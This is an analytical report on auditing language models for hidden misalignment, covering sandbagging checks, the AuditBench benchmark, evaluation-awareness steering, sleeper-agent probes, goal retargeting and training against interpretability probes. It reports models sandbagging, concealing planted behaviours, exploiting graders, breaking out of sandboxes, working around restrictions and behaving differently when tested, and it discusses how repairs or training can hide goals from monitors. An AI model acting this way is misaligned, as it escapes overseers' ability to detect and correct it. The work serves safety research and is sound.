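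To check Opus 4.6 for sandbagging, Anthropic had an older Claude model grade 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for signs that Opus 4.6 was holding back. A researcher reviewed the suspicious transcripts and found no explicit case. Anthropic also searched about 200 tasks for ones where a later checkpoint did clearly worse than an earlier one. Of the eight it found, three came from refusals and two from tests that the model had nearly mastered. Anthropic had no clear explanation for two others, but judged the drops harmless after a brief look.

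In the third check, the researchers suppressed the model's internal signals for "this is a test" and for refusal while it answered practical biology questions. If the model had been hiding its knowledge because it recognised a test, its accuracy should have risen, but it did not change significantly. This is useful evidence that transcripts cannot provide. However, the biology questions were not the dangerous-capability tests themselves, and Anthropic still thinks the check could miss sufficiently subtle sandbagging.

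### How internals tools compare with behavioural ones

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench so that researchers could repeatedly compare auditing tools on many models. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. Combining the 14 behaviours with each planting method and each concealment method produced 56 models.

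The auditor is an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model it is auditing, and in most conditions it has one additional tool. After a fixed amount of investigation it makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them is right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool.

| Addition to ordinary chat | How it works | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
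| Nothing | | 35.5% |
| Text completion at scale | A helper model writes many openings, which the audited model continues outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User simulation at scale | The audited model writes what a user might say, in many contexts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling at scale | The helper writes the first words of the audited model's answers | 51.6% |
| Automated test conversations | The agent reads summaries of conversations that another auditing program has held with the model | 30.9% |
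| Honesty steering | The agent sees answers with and without a push towards honesty inside the model | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all behavioural. They depend heavily on the helper model, since the agent did no better than with ordinary chat when it had to write the prompts for the same techniques itself.

Tools that use the model's internals helped only with the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and then learned to imitate evasive answers. The five internals tools averaged a 46.9% success rate on these models, against 40.2% for chat alone. For models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations instead, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. When models were trained to conceal the behaviour by penalising confessions, the internals tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest models, which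 had learned from conversations and then had their confessions penalised, no tool of any kind improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

On these figures, internals tools reach the rung of added evidence only for some models, and no tool tested comes close to detection. The best one still missed 42% of the behaviours, even with ten guesses per audit. Every model in the benchmark also had something to find, and the agent knew it, so the results say nothing about false alarms. These could be a serious problem. Models under honesty steering often admitted to misalignment they did not have, and the agent wasted its time on false leads. (An honesty tool also made Wang and colleagues' auditor worse at finding an age bias.)

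An optimist can reply that the agent, not the tool, was often at fault. One hidden behaviour was cheating on impossible coding problems by writing the expected test results into the program. A sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activity into features, found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have followed it up. The agent did follow the hint in another case, where the model was biased against AI regulation. It detected the bias in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, though it did so in 15 with each of two behavioural tools.

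Another limitation is that the researchers used three of the five internals tools to read the model's activity on 50 generic prompts. One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, which generic prompts would probably never trigger. None of the internals tools helped to find it. User simulation at scale helped to find it in 14 or 15 of 16 audits of the models trained to imitate evasive answers, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. So auditors who read a model's internals still need to put it in the right situation. A good audit would probably use behavioural tools to generate varied situations and internals tools to see what the model represents in each.

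### When the model recognises the audit

Evaluation awareness is the problem auditors have studied most with internals tools, and it shows how hard intervention and confirmation can be. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers wrote pairs of prompts, one implying that the model was being tested and the other implying that it was not. They used the difference in the model's internal activity between the two to find a direction that represents "this is a test". They then pushed the model's activity away from that direction during an automated audit, but only mildly, because a stronger push made its output degenerate. As a control, they did the same with directions unrelated to testing, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it.

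The researchers tried four such directions, and only one had a clear effect. It came from contrasting an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with an AI having a conversation. When they suppressed it, Opus 4.6 mentioned testing less and misbehaved moderately more, mostly by cooperating with harmful instructions and misuse. The random directions had much smaller effects. In scenarios that tempt the model to blackmail someone, frame someone for a crime or sabotage research, misbehaviour stayed near zero throughout.

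Anthropic offered two explanations for the increase. Opus 4.6 may behave better in tests than it would in real use, in which case the ordinary test results are too optimistic. Or checking for a test may be part of how the model recognises attempted misuse, in which case it would also run that check in real use, and refuse. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, though which one is correct matters a great deal for a release decision.

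The researchers then checked whether the suppression had worked. They took 50 random points from each transcript of the blackmail scenario, asked an activation oracle to describe the model's activity at each point, and counted the model as aware in that transcript if any description mentioned a test. After suppression, the model almost never wrote that it was in a test, but by this measure it still often represented the idea internally. An auditor who counted only written mentions would have wrongly concluded that the suppression had removed the awareness.

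In tests of a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, one of the meaningless control directions reduced written mentions of testing about as much as the real ones did. The reduction might therefore have come from disturbing the network in any direction, regardless of its meaning. This is one of several points in a published critique of the Opus 4.8 system card. The critic argues that Anthropic states some conclusions more confidently than its methods justify, but does not claim that the model is unsafe.

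The critique also covers what a model leaves out of its written reasoning. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 wrote about pleasing its grader in ways that departed from the point of the task. When Anthropic read the model's internals, it found some awareness of a grader in about 5% of the episodes it sampled, and awareness that seemed exploitative in about 0.5%. The critic suggests that the model may exploit graders more often than its written reasoning shows, that the tool may be detecting something that only resembles exploitation, or that the awareness may be real but harmless for now. Auditors could test these explanations by suppressing the signal and checking whether the quality of the model's work changes, but they would need a better control than the one used for evaluation awareness.

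The critic's other main concern is that the judges resemble the model they judge. Claude Opus 4.7 summarised the training transcripts that Anthropic screened for problems, and a version of it helped run about 2,600 audit conversations. Opus 4.7 also scored how well Opus 4.8 followed Anthropic's published principles. Models from one family may share blind spots. Anthropic tested whether its judge gives higher marks to work labelled as Claude's, but this test would not reveal an error that both models make. Outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, repeated some of the work on a smaller set of scenarios. The institute also found that Opus 4.8, when asked, could tell tests from records of real use with 79% accuracy, up from 68% for Opus 4.7.

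Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest model, released in November 2026, more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than any other recent Claude model except Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the model's audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos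 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

In cheema's view, the most important figure is missing. Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness of being tested changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or whether it makes that behaviour better or worse, so readers cannot tell how far to discount the other results. A model could recognise every test and still be trustworthy if it behaved the same way outside tests, a property cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks for this in its published principles for Claude.

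Another result for the same model shows why the missing estimate matters. Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed computer environment), where most tasks could be solved only by breaking out. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The drop may reflect a great improvement in the model's character, or it may partly reflect a better ability to recognise a test. The two measurements come from different tests, so the published figures can't show which explanation is right. The obvious next experiment would be to suppress the model's awareness of being tested during the sandbox test, with good controls.

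Auditors can get around part of the problem by confirming their findings in real use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several things Claude did unprompted, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website, exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. However, auditors can confirm a finding this way only after the model has acted.

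### From findings to a decision

At present, an alignment assessment is one argument among several in a developer's case for releasing a model. One of the eight claims about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models and of deliberately misaligned training, the way it trained these models, and the alignment assessment. From the assessment alone, it concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely". One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

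According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledged when Mythos 5.2 came out that the model's greater abilities had weakened the argument from the assessment, but held that the other arguments were enough to support the conclusion. He broadly agrees, but he worries about Anthropic describing each model's risk as a change from the previous report, because the company could dismiss one small change after another until the original argument was no longer credible.

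In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment causes a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how the company's models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. In late September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 repeated the estimate of "low". The August increase was the largest recent change in the estimate, and it did not come from an audit. If audits worked as the plan requires, they would usually reveal a problem of this kind before an incident did.

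Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and a risk report every three to six months. More recently, it has also begun publishing reports between releases, including its October account of unintended actions. These records have gaps that an outside auditor would want to fill. In the October account, Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations and some details of each case, partly because publishing them would expose weaknesses in those organisations' systems.

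### How close audits are to routine

A goal that Anthropic set and later retired is the best public record of how far there is still to go. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) archives the goals that the company has completed or changed in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set the goal of carrying out systematic alignment assessments by 1 October. The assessments would use interpretability in a way that gave "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", and the company would test the whole procedure on deliberately misaligned models.

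Under the goal, Anthropic would audit any model significantly more capable than those in the previous risk report before releasing it publicly. For powerful internal models, including those that carry out large-scale research on their own, it could finish the audit within a reasonable time after they came into use. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could allow temporary internal use before the audit was complete, and the company expected the officer usually would.

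Anthropic had high confidence in the behavioural parts of the goal but only moderate confidence in the interpretability parts. It warned that applying interpretability to a new frontier model might take until after the model's first release, when an audit would be too late to prevent that release. This is partly because researchers have to rebuild some tools, such as sparse autoencoders, for each new model.

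Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October 2026. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all recent system cards included interpretability evidence. It had tested its arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. It had also tried systematically checking its training data against Claude's principles, but stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Anthropic said it wanted more time to think about which goals are most effective for alignment. It explicitly kept only the commitment to update the public version of the principles.

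Interpretability is now a regular part of Anthropic's audits, which it was not a few years ago. The company did not report whether the interpretability evidence went beyond what behavioural methods had shown, which was the most demanding part of the goal. The finding on grader awareness in Opus 4.8 arguably did, since grader awareness appeared far less in the model's written reasoning. But that finding has three possible explanations, which makes it a weak basis for blocking a release.

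Anthropic's schedule has since become slightly more favourable to audits. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would wait at least two weeks after training a model before using it to help train the next one, as An ninh Thủ đô's *Anthropic hoãn ra mắt mô hình AI mới* reports. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, he also postponed the first stage of training for the next generation from November to January, partly to raise alignment standards beforehand, and said the delay might be longer if progress was unsatisfactory. The two-week wait gives auditors some time with a model before it helps train its successor, but as reported, it doesn't require the model to pass an audit.

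### What changes at detection and clearance

If the tools reached the detection rung of the ladder, where they could catch most of the problems that exist, developers should begin auditing during training instead of waiting for the finished model. Anthropic already does an early version of this by comparing which features become more or less active between checkpoints. With Opus 4.6, it found mostly reassuring changes, such as more attention to factual accuracy in training that rewarded honesty. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same method revealed a dramatic rise in evaluation awareness on alignment tests. Auditing every checkpoint would show developers roughly when a flaw appeared, and therefore which training data to suspect. They could then return to a version from before the flaw.

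Frequent audits increase the number of false alarms. Suppose the tools wrongly flag 5% of good models, as in the earlier example, and a developer scans ten checkpoints. If the errors are independent, a good model has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of setting off at least one alarm. The true figure would probably be lower, because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other. For the same reason, tools that miss a flaw at one checkpoint are likely to miss it at the next, so ten scans help much less than ten independent chances to catch it would. Developers would need a rule for handling alarms, such as intervening on the suspected feature and looking for the behaviour before stopping a training run.

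At the detection rung, the audit could also begin to block releases. A problem that auditors had confirmed by intervention and in behaviour would block the release, whatever the other evidence. A clean result should not be enough to permit one, because the tools would still miss too many misaligned models. The exception for internal use would also need to change. A model that does research on its own can do damage inside the company before it is released, so the audit should be complete before that work begins. This would work only if the tools were ready when the model was, which Anthropic doubted in February.

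At the clearance rung, the audit could permit a release as well as block one. To justify this, the developer would have to measure the audit's miss rate on models as hard to audit as the new one. In AuditBench, averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. A developer who tested its tools only on the easier group would badly overestimate how well they work on harder models.

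Clearance would also let developers run fewer behavioural tests. The best ones to drop are contrived scenarios designed to tempt a model into revealing a bad goal. Anthropic considers its blackmail scenario one of its more unrealistic tests, and Opus 4.6 showed very high rates of unspoken evaluation awareness in it, so the scenario's results are already hard to interpret. Developers would still need to test whether a model makes mistakes, how capable it is, and how easily users can talk it into causing harm, since a model with good aims can fail all of these tests. At the detection rung, they should keep the contrived scenarios too, because behavioural tests and internals tools may each miss models that the other would catch.

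Before dropping any test, a developer should find out why it has stopped producing results. Anthropic's check of its training data found nothing new, which could mean that the existing reviews were catching everything or that both missed the same problems. Planting some bad data and seeing which of the two catches it would help distinguish these explanations. The same exercise would work for a behavioural test that a developer wants to replace with an internal scan.

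## Correcting a model's goals once they can be read

An audit can show that a model is misaligned without showing how to fix it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a 2024 example in which MacDiarmid and colleagues tried to detect sleeper agents, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt. The team built a probe by contrasting the model's activity on pairs of short texts, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no. Although these texts contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, the probe scored a prompt with the trigger higher than one without it in more than 99% of comparisons.

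The score doesn't show what the trigger is, how the model recognises it or which weights produce the misbehaviour. A safety filter can block the model's output without this information, but a developer who wants to remove the misbehaviour needs at least some of it. The developer can discard the model and train another, change the data or rewards, edit the model's internals, or retarget the model by replacing its goal directly. Each option generally requires more understanding of the model than the one before.

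### Discarding the model

This is the second chance that Chris Olah hoped for. The developer only has to know that the model's goal is bad, not how the model stores it. According to Evan Hubinger's 2019 summary, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah also wanted developers to look for flaws throughout development, so that they would rarely have to throw away a finished model.

The weakness of this option is that the next model may have the same flaw. Suppose a training recipe always produces misaligned models and the audit catches 95% of them. If the audit's errors are independent, a developer who trains 20 models this way has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of seeing at least one pass. In practice, models from one recipe will resemble each other, so the tools may catch all of them or none. Either way, if the developer repeats the recipe until a model passes, that model will still be misaligned.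 A plan should therefore limit attempts per recipe and treat every failed audit as evidence that the recipe itself is bad.

### Changing the data or the reward

To change the recipe sensibly, the developer has to know what caused the flaw. Sometimes the audit reveals the cause, as it did with the wrong answer key in Claude Opus 4.6's geometry training. The obvious fix in that case is to correct the key and retrain from an earlier checkpoint. A bad goal will rarely have such a simple cause. It could come from thousands of slightly flawed rewards, none of which looks wrong to a reviewer.

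Olah hoped that interpretability would eventually make this kind of detective work unnecessary. With what he calls deliberate design, engineers who understood why their models work would know in advance how the next one was likely to fail. Hubinger's summary compares this to building bridges. Someone who has only seen people build bridges by piling up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one. After seeing an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, that person would find it alarming if a bridge had not been analysed.

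Deliberate design would probably also make AI more capable, which is a drawback if capabilities are already advancing too fast. Olah accepted this and thought the main question was whether design based on understanding could beat automated trial and error. If it could, progress would speed up, but developers would also understand what they were building. If it couldn't, neither the benefit nor the harm would appear, and interpretability would still be useful for audits. This reasoning leaves out a middle case, in which researchers understand enough to make a model more capable but not enough to find out what its goals are. Developers who plan to rely on deliberate design should check whether the understanding that improves capabilities is arriving before the understanding that reveals goals.

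### Editing the model

Steering is the simplest edit, but it is a poor way to correct a goal because it leaves the weights unchanged. The goal returns as soon as someone stops steering or runs a copy without it. So far, steering has been more useful in audits. Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested may show testers how it would otherwise behave, but doesn't change its goals.

Researchers can also make small permanent edits to the facts stored in a model. A technique called ROME finds the parts of a model that most affect a particular fact and alters them slightly, for example so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such an edit is fairly easy to check, because the fact has a limited set of consequences that researchers can ask about. An edit to a goal would be harder to check, because a goal can affect any decision the model makes, including in situations that nobody has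 thought to test.

A newer approach, which Neel Nanda discusses in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), edits the model during training to influence what it learns. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples sometimes makes it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In work that Nanda contributed to, researchers identified the directions that represent unwanted concepts and removed them while the model was learning from such examples. Training adjusts the weights in whatever way reduces errors most easily, so it will bypass the edit if the model can only score well by using the unwanted concept. If the model can also score well by learning something harmless, the edit only has to make the harmful lesson harder to learn than the harmless one. Nanda writes that this "seems to somewhat work".

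Preventing a model from learning something bad is easier than removing a goal it already has, and this method requires developers to know before training starts which concept to remove. None of these edits comes close to the precise change of goal that retargeting would require.

### Wentworth's proposal

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued that anyone with excellent interpretability tools could skip most of the complicated schemes for training safe AI. He called his alternative "Just Retarget the Search". By search he means a process that takes in a goal and returns a plan for reaching it. A car's route planner is a simple example, because the driver can enter a new destination without rebuilding the planner.

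The proposal rests on two assumptions:

- The model has its own concept of something worth aiming at, such as human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility (willingness to let people correct it). This would follow from some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different minds learning about the same world arrive at largely the same concepts.
- Training has produced a general-purpose search process inside the model. The argument for expecting this is that a system with many different problems to solve can do so more compactly with one planner that accepts any goal than with a separate method for each.

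If both hold, the developer takes three steps:

1. Find the model's internal concept of the desired target.
2. Find its general-purpose search process.
3. Rewire the search process, or set its input, so that it aims at that concept.

A coding model might learn to aim at passing automatic checks instead of writing working code. Its developers would then look for the model's concept of what the user wants the program to do and the part that plans the code, and connect the two. This would leave all the model's programming knowledge in place, including how to fool the checks, but remove its reason to fool them.

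Wentworth expected the details to be messier. Developers would probably have to combine the model's concepts to specify the target, because no single concept would match what they wanted. They might also have to retarget the model repeatedly during training, while its search process was still forming, because it could become dangerous if they waited.

Retargeting is attractive because the model's goal would no longer depend on whatever training produced. Wentworth claims it would completely eliminate the inner alignment problem, which is that training can give a model a different goal from the one its developers intended. Developers would still face the outer alignment problem of choosing the right goal. Wentworth thinks most other schemes only move the difficulty around, whereas his removes one part and makes the rest easy to see. He doesn't claim that retargeting is safe enough for a superintelligence,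 where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

### Do capable models plan this way?

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed in the comments on Wentworth's post that retargeting was an interesting baseline, but he doubted that the systems people worry about would contain the required kind of search process. A model limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so it might use rules of thumb to pick out ten, or a million, and compare only those. Most of the model's intelligence would then lie in the rules of thumb. If those were tuned to the old goal, a model given a new goal would still be choosing among plans picked to serve the old one.

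Wentworth replied that good rules of thumb often depend on the surroundings and not on the goal. Someone solving a maze can start by ignoring the walls and preferring paths that reduce the straight-line distance to the exit. That rule works for any start and exit. The method behind it is to drop some of the constraints, solve the easier problem and use the answer as a guide, which works for many other problems too. People also show that flexible planning is possible. Wentworth's example was an acquaintance whose job had included resolving neighbours' complaints about a party, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas, tasks so varied that nobody could have had a specialised method ready for each.

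Shah then asked which part of such a system developers would change. A planner that handles one subproblem after another receives a new goal each time, and something else in the model chooses those goals. Wentworth answered that developers should retarget only the outermost call, meaning the top-level problem that all the subproblems serve. The model would still set its own smaller goals. Shah accepted that a trained model could have this structure and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, but he still expected real systems to be more specialised, with search playing a minor part.

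Retargeting an AI could make it less capable if its skills are specialised for its original goal. One commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess engine that combines search with rules for judging who is likely to win and a table of solved endgames. If someone retargeted it to keep as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but the rules would lead to bad moves and the table would be useless. A retargeted AI might similarly lose to rivals that kept their original goals and the skills that went with them. Another participant thought that this would matter less for AI with general abilities, and that developers with tools this good could retarget all the relevant systems. The objection is therefore strongest where several companies or countries compete and only some of them retarget their systems.

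Shah's other objection is that retargeting would not benefit from tools that are only fairly good. A developer who found the search process but misidentified the target would just give the model a different wrong goal. In a debate between two AIs, by contrast, weak tools might let one AI show the judge that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens, even if nobody understands the rest of the opponent's network. Wentworth agreed that Shah's two objections were the points their disagreement depended on. He also argued that if his assumptions failed, many rival schemes would fail too, and that a model without general-purpose search might not be very dangerous anyway. That last claim is risky to rely on, since a model with only specialised skills could still do a great deal of harm if it were excellent at hacking.

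Partial success at retargeting would also be useful. As another commenter noted, developers who could locate the search process and read its goal, but not change it, could train a new model and check its goal as soon as one formed. If the goal was wrong, they might be able to discard the model without finishing an expensive training run.

Little has happened since to settle the argument. *Searching for Search* (2022) warned that researchers lacked a good definition of search and didn't know how it would look inside a neural network. Retargeting was still the centre of Wentworth's plan in December 2025, but his annual update, *The Plan* (2025), concentrates on the theory of natural abstractions that would have to come first. It calls the question of how a network represents the structure of the world "wide open".

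Engineers could avoid some of these problems by building the planner themselves and training only the model's knowledge of the world. They would then already know where the search process was and how to set its goal. They would still have to find the right concept in the trained part, and keep the system safe until it had learned that concept.

### Choosing the target

Retargeting would make the choice of goal matter much more, because the model would pursue exactly the goal its developers chose. Wentworth guesses that a model is more likely to have a usable concept of what the user intends, or of how a human would act, than of human values. But a model that aims at what its user intends will help a malicious user, so its developers would still need restrictions on misuse. A model that imitates people would also imitate their faults.

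Even a well-chosen concept can change its meaning as the model learns. Someone told in 1700 to protect all fish would probably have included whales, and on learning that whales are mammals would have had to decide whether to keep protecting them. A model that discovers new science or new ways of acting will keep encountering cases that its concepts don't settle, and the developers' intention won't settle all of them either.

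A commenter on *The Plan* goes further, arguing that concepts such as love and humour may come naturally to people because of how human minds work, and that an AI with a different kind of mind might have no close equivalent. The way people revise their values as they learn and reflect may also depend on having a human mind, so an AI that started with a perfect copy of today's human values might revise them in a direction no human would endorse. The commenter concludes that the target would have to be indirect, something like "what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer", and doubts that an AI would form such a concept unprompted or that anyone could point a search process at it.

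These difficulties are a good reason to prefer corrigibility, at least for the first models. Wentworth wants a target that "fails gracefully", and a model that accepts correction gives its developers a chance to notice a bad choice of target and try again. Corrigibility also postpones the hardest philosophical questions until people have better tools and more time. But the model's good behaviour would then depend on whoever corrects it, and an editing tool precise enough to make a model corrigible could equally make it loyal to a single executive or government.

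### Training on the readings

Developers could correct a model's goals through training instead of editing the model by hand. They would run an interpretability tool during training and penalise the model whenever the tool detected deception, just as they already penalise wrong answers. Olah saw the appeal of this in 2019 and compared it to teachers asking students to show their working, but he also saw the danger that the model might learn only to look right.

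Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about misaligned AI, stated the objection in general terms in 2022. He argued that penalising the thoughts a detector flags makes them rarer, but also favours bad thoughts that the detector misses. He concluded that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," a line Steven Byrnes quotes in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz later named this kind of training the Most Forbidden Technique. His rule is to train only on a model's final output, never on the method by which the model reached it, because developers need a view of the method that training hasn't altered to detect misbehaviour.

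*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains why discarding models that fail a detector has a different effect from training models to pass it. Suppose Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French, and both test people by asking them to translate one sentence. Alice stops passers-by until one of them can translate it, and that person very probably speaks French. Bob puts the sentence on a poster beforehand, and the first person to come along looks up the translation. Alice's test works because nobody prepared for it. Likewise, if 90% of models are misaligned and a test judges 90% of models correctly, half of the models that pass an unexpected test will be aligned. If developers train models to pass and the test is easy to fool, the aligned share will probably stay at about 10%.

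The same reasoning applies to repairs, even when most of them succeed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are misaligned, and an audit catches 95 of them but also wrongly flags 45 good models. Suppose also that repair removes the bad goal in four cases out of five, and in the fifth hides it so well that the model passes a second audit.

| | Discard flagged models | Repair flagged models |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models that the audit missed | 5 | 5 |
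| Misaligned models whose goal the repair only hid | 0 | 19 |
| All accepted models | 860 | 1,000 |
| Share of accepted models that are misaligned | 0.58% | 2.4% |

Repair leaves much less risk than the 10% that would remain without an audit, but about four times as much as discarding does. To match discarding, repair would have to hide the goal in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The extra risk is concentrated in the repaired models. Of these 140 models, 19 are misaligned, or nearly 14%, which makes a repaired model about 23 times as likely to be misaligned as one that passed the first time. Developers should therefore record which models have been repaired and restrict them more tightly.

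Discarding models requires little extra training in this example, since the developer trains an average of only 1.16 models for each one accepted. With the same tools and repair method, repair leaves less risk than discarding once more than about 82% of models are misaligned, because so many of the models that pass the first audit are then misaligned ones that it missed. At that point, though, roughly one in five accepted models is misaligned under either policy, and no sensible developer would release any of them.

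How far developers can trust a repair depends on how often repairs hide the goal instead of removing it, and nobody has measured this for natural flaws in frontier models. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) both report experiments showing that training can make a reading look better while the model keeps the property it was meant to lose.

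Those who would still train this way don't dispute that. Nanda argues in his essay that all training pushes a model towards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason why this should be acceptable for outputs and forbidden for internals. Some things developers want are also much easier to specify internally, such as that the model does the right thing for the right reason and not only because it knows someone is watching. He wants research on the question and is undecided about using the method in frontier models.

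Critics answered that developers need at least one detector that has never been used in training. If developers train against the model's internals and the bad behaviour disappears, they would naturally suspect that it is still there but hidden, and they may have nothing further inside the model to check. One critic also expected companies to adopt any method that seemed to stop reward hacking unless others had already proved that it damaged the tools, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong people. Nanda replied that interpretability includes many techniques and that breaking one needn't break the others. This may well be right, but it could hold for some pairs of techniques and not others, so a developer would have to test it before relying on it.

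Early results are more encouraging than the general argument suggests. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, researchers kept updating their probes as the model changed. The model gave fewer harmful and dishonest answers, and new probes trained from scratch afterwards could still detect both properties. This is some evidence against Nanda's guess that regular updating would be the more worrying version because it might teach a model to be unreadable by any probe. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) also found that probes retrained after fine-tuning could still detect toxic language with high accuracy, but its measurements were noisy and it didn't test deception. Toxicity is also an easy case because anyone can see it in the output, while reading the model's internals may provide the only evidence of a hidden goal.

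Penalizing a model when a probe detects harmfulness can also teach it only what to avoid, because the probe doesn't specify what a good answer looks like. Someone who trained away every sign of a bad goal would still have to choose a good one and train the model toward it.

Byrnes defends a different design. He thinks Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz are right about language models, unless the tools become thorough enough to detect every bad thought, which he considers unlikely. But he argues that the human brain already trains on something like an internal reading. People feel bad when they believe that a distant friend is suffering, so a belief alone must be able to trigger the reward signal. This doesn't teach people to hide their beliefs from themselves, or at least not directly, because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, and the reward changes desires while what actually happens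 continues to correct beliefs.

An AI built like this could learn from readings of its beliefs without any direct pressure to disguise them. Language models have no such division, although some researchers hope to create one by letting these rewards change only certain weights. Byrnes also concedes that the protection is incomplete. If the AI by chance tried a deceptive plan that didn't set off the alarm, and the plan succeeded, the reward would make it more likely to try that again. He regards the idea as a research direction that isn't obviously doomed, which is far from enough for a safety plan to rely on it.

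Keeping the readings out of training wouldn't guarantee that they stay reliable either. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* notes that existing training methods already threaten developers' ability to monitor models, and *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of alignment. On that view, developers must decide which measures to train on and which to hold back. How well they can still tell whether the model is aligned depends on the measures they hold back.

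Models with planted flaws are well suited to working this out, because researchers can check whether the flaw has gone. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that detecting misalignment lets researchers try out cures and check them, and that they learn more when the detector is more robust. They could take the 56 models in AuditBench, train each one against a single auditing tool, and then measure how often the hidden behaviour still occurs and how well the other tools still find it. If the behaviour became rare and the other tools kept working, developers would have some grounds for using that tool in repairs. Until then, they should discard a flagged model where practical, and otherwise check the repair with a tool that wasn't used to make it. In the example above, that tool would have to catch about 18 of the 19 hidden goals to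 bring the risk back down to roughly 0.6%.

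## Checking models under international agreements

Verification is the process by which states check each other's compliance with a treaty, and anyone designing it has to assume that some states will cheat. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore focus on chips, data centres and the size of training runs, which inspectors can count or measure, rather than on judging the models themselves.

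### What inspectors can count

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect unauthorised data centres and training runs. Five need no permission from the suspected state: satellite and infrared images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial records. Three involve inspecting data centres, chip factories or AI developers, and two depend on chips that report their own location or use. A determined state can evade any one of these, for instance by burying a data centre and pumping the heat into a large body of water.

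Chips are the best thing to count because nobody can train a powerful model without them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND, argue that electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up so little space that a state could easily hide them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. The supply chain is narrow, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many small sites.

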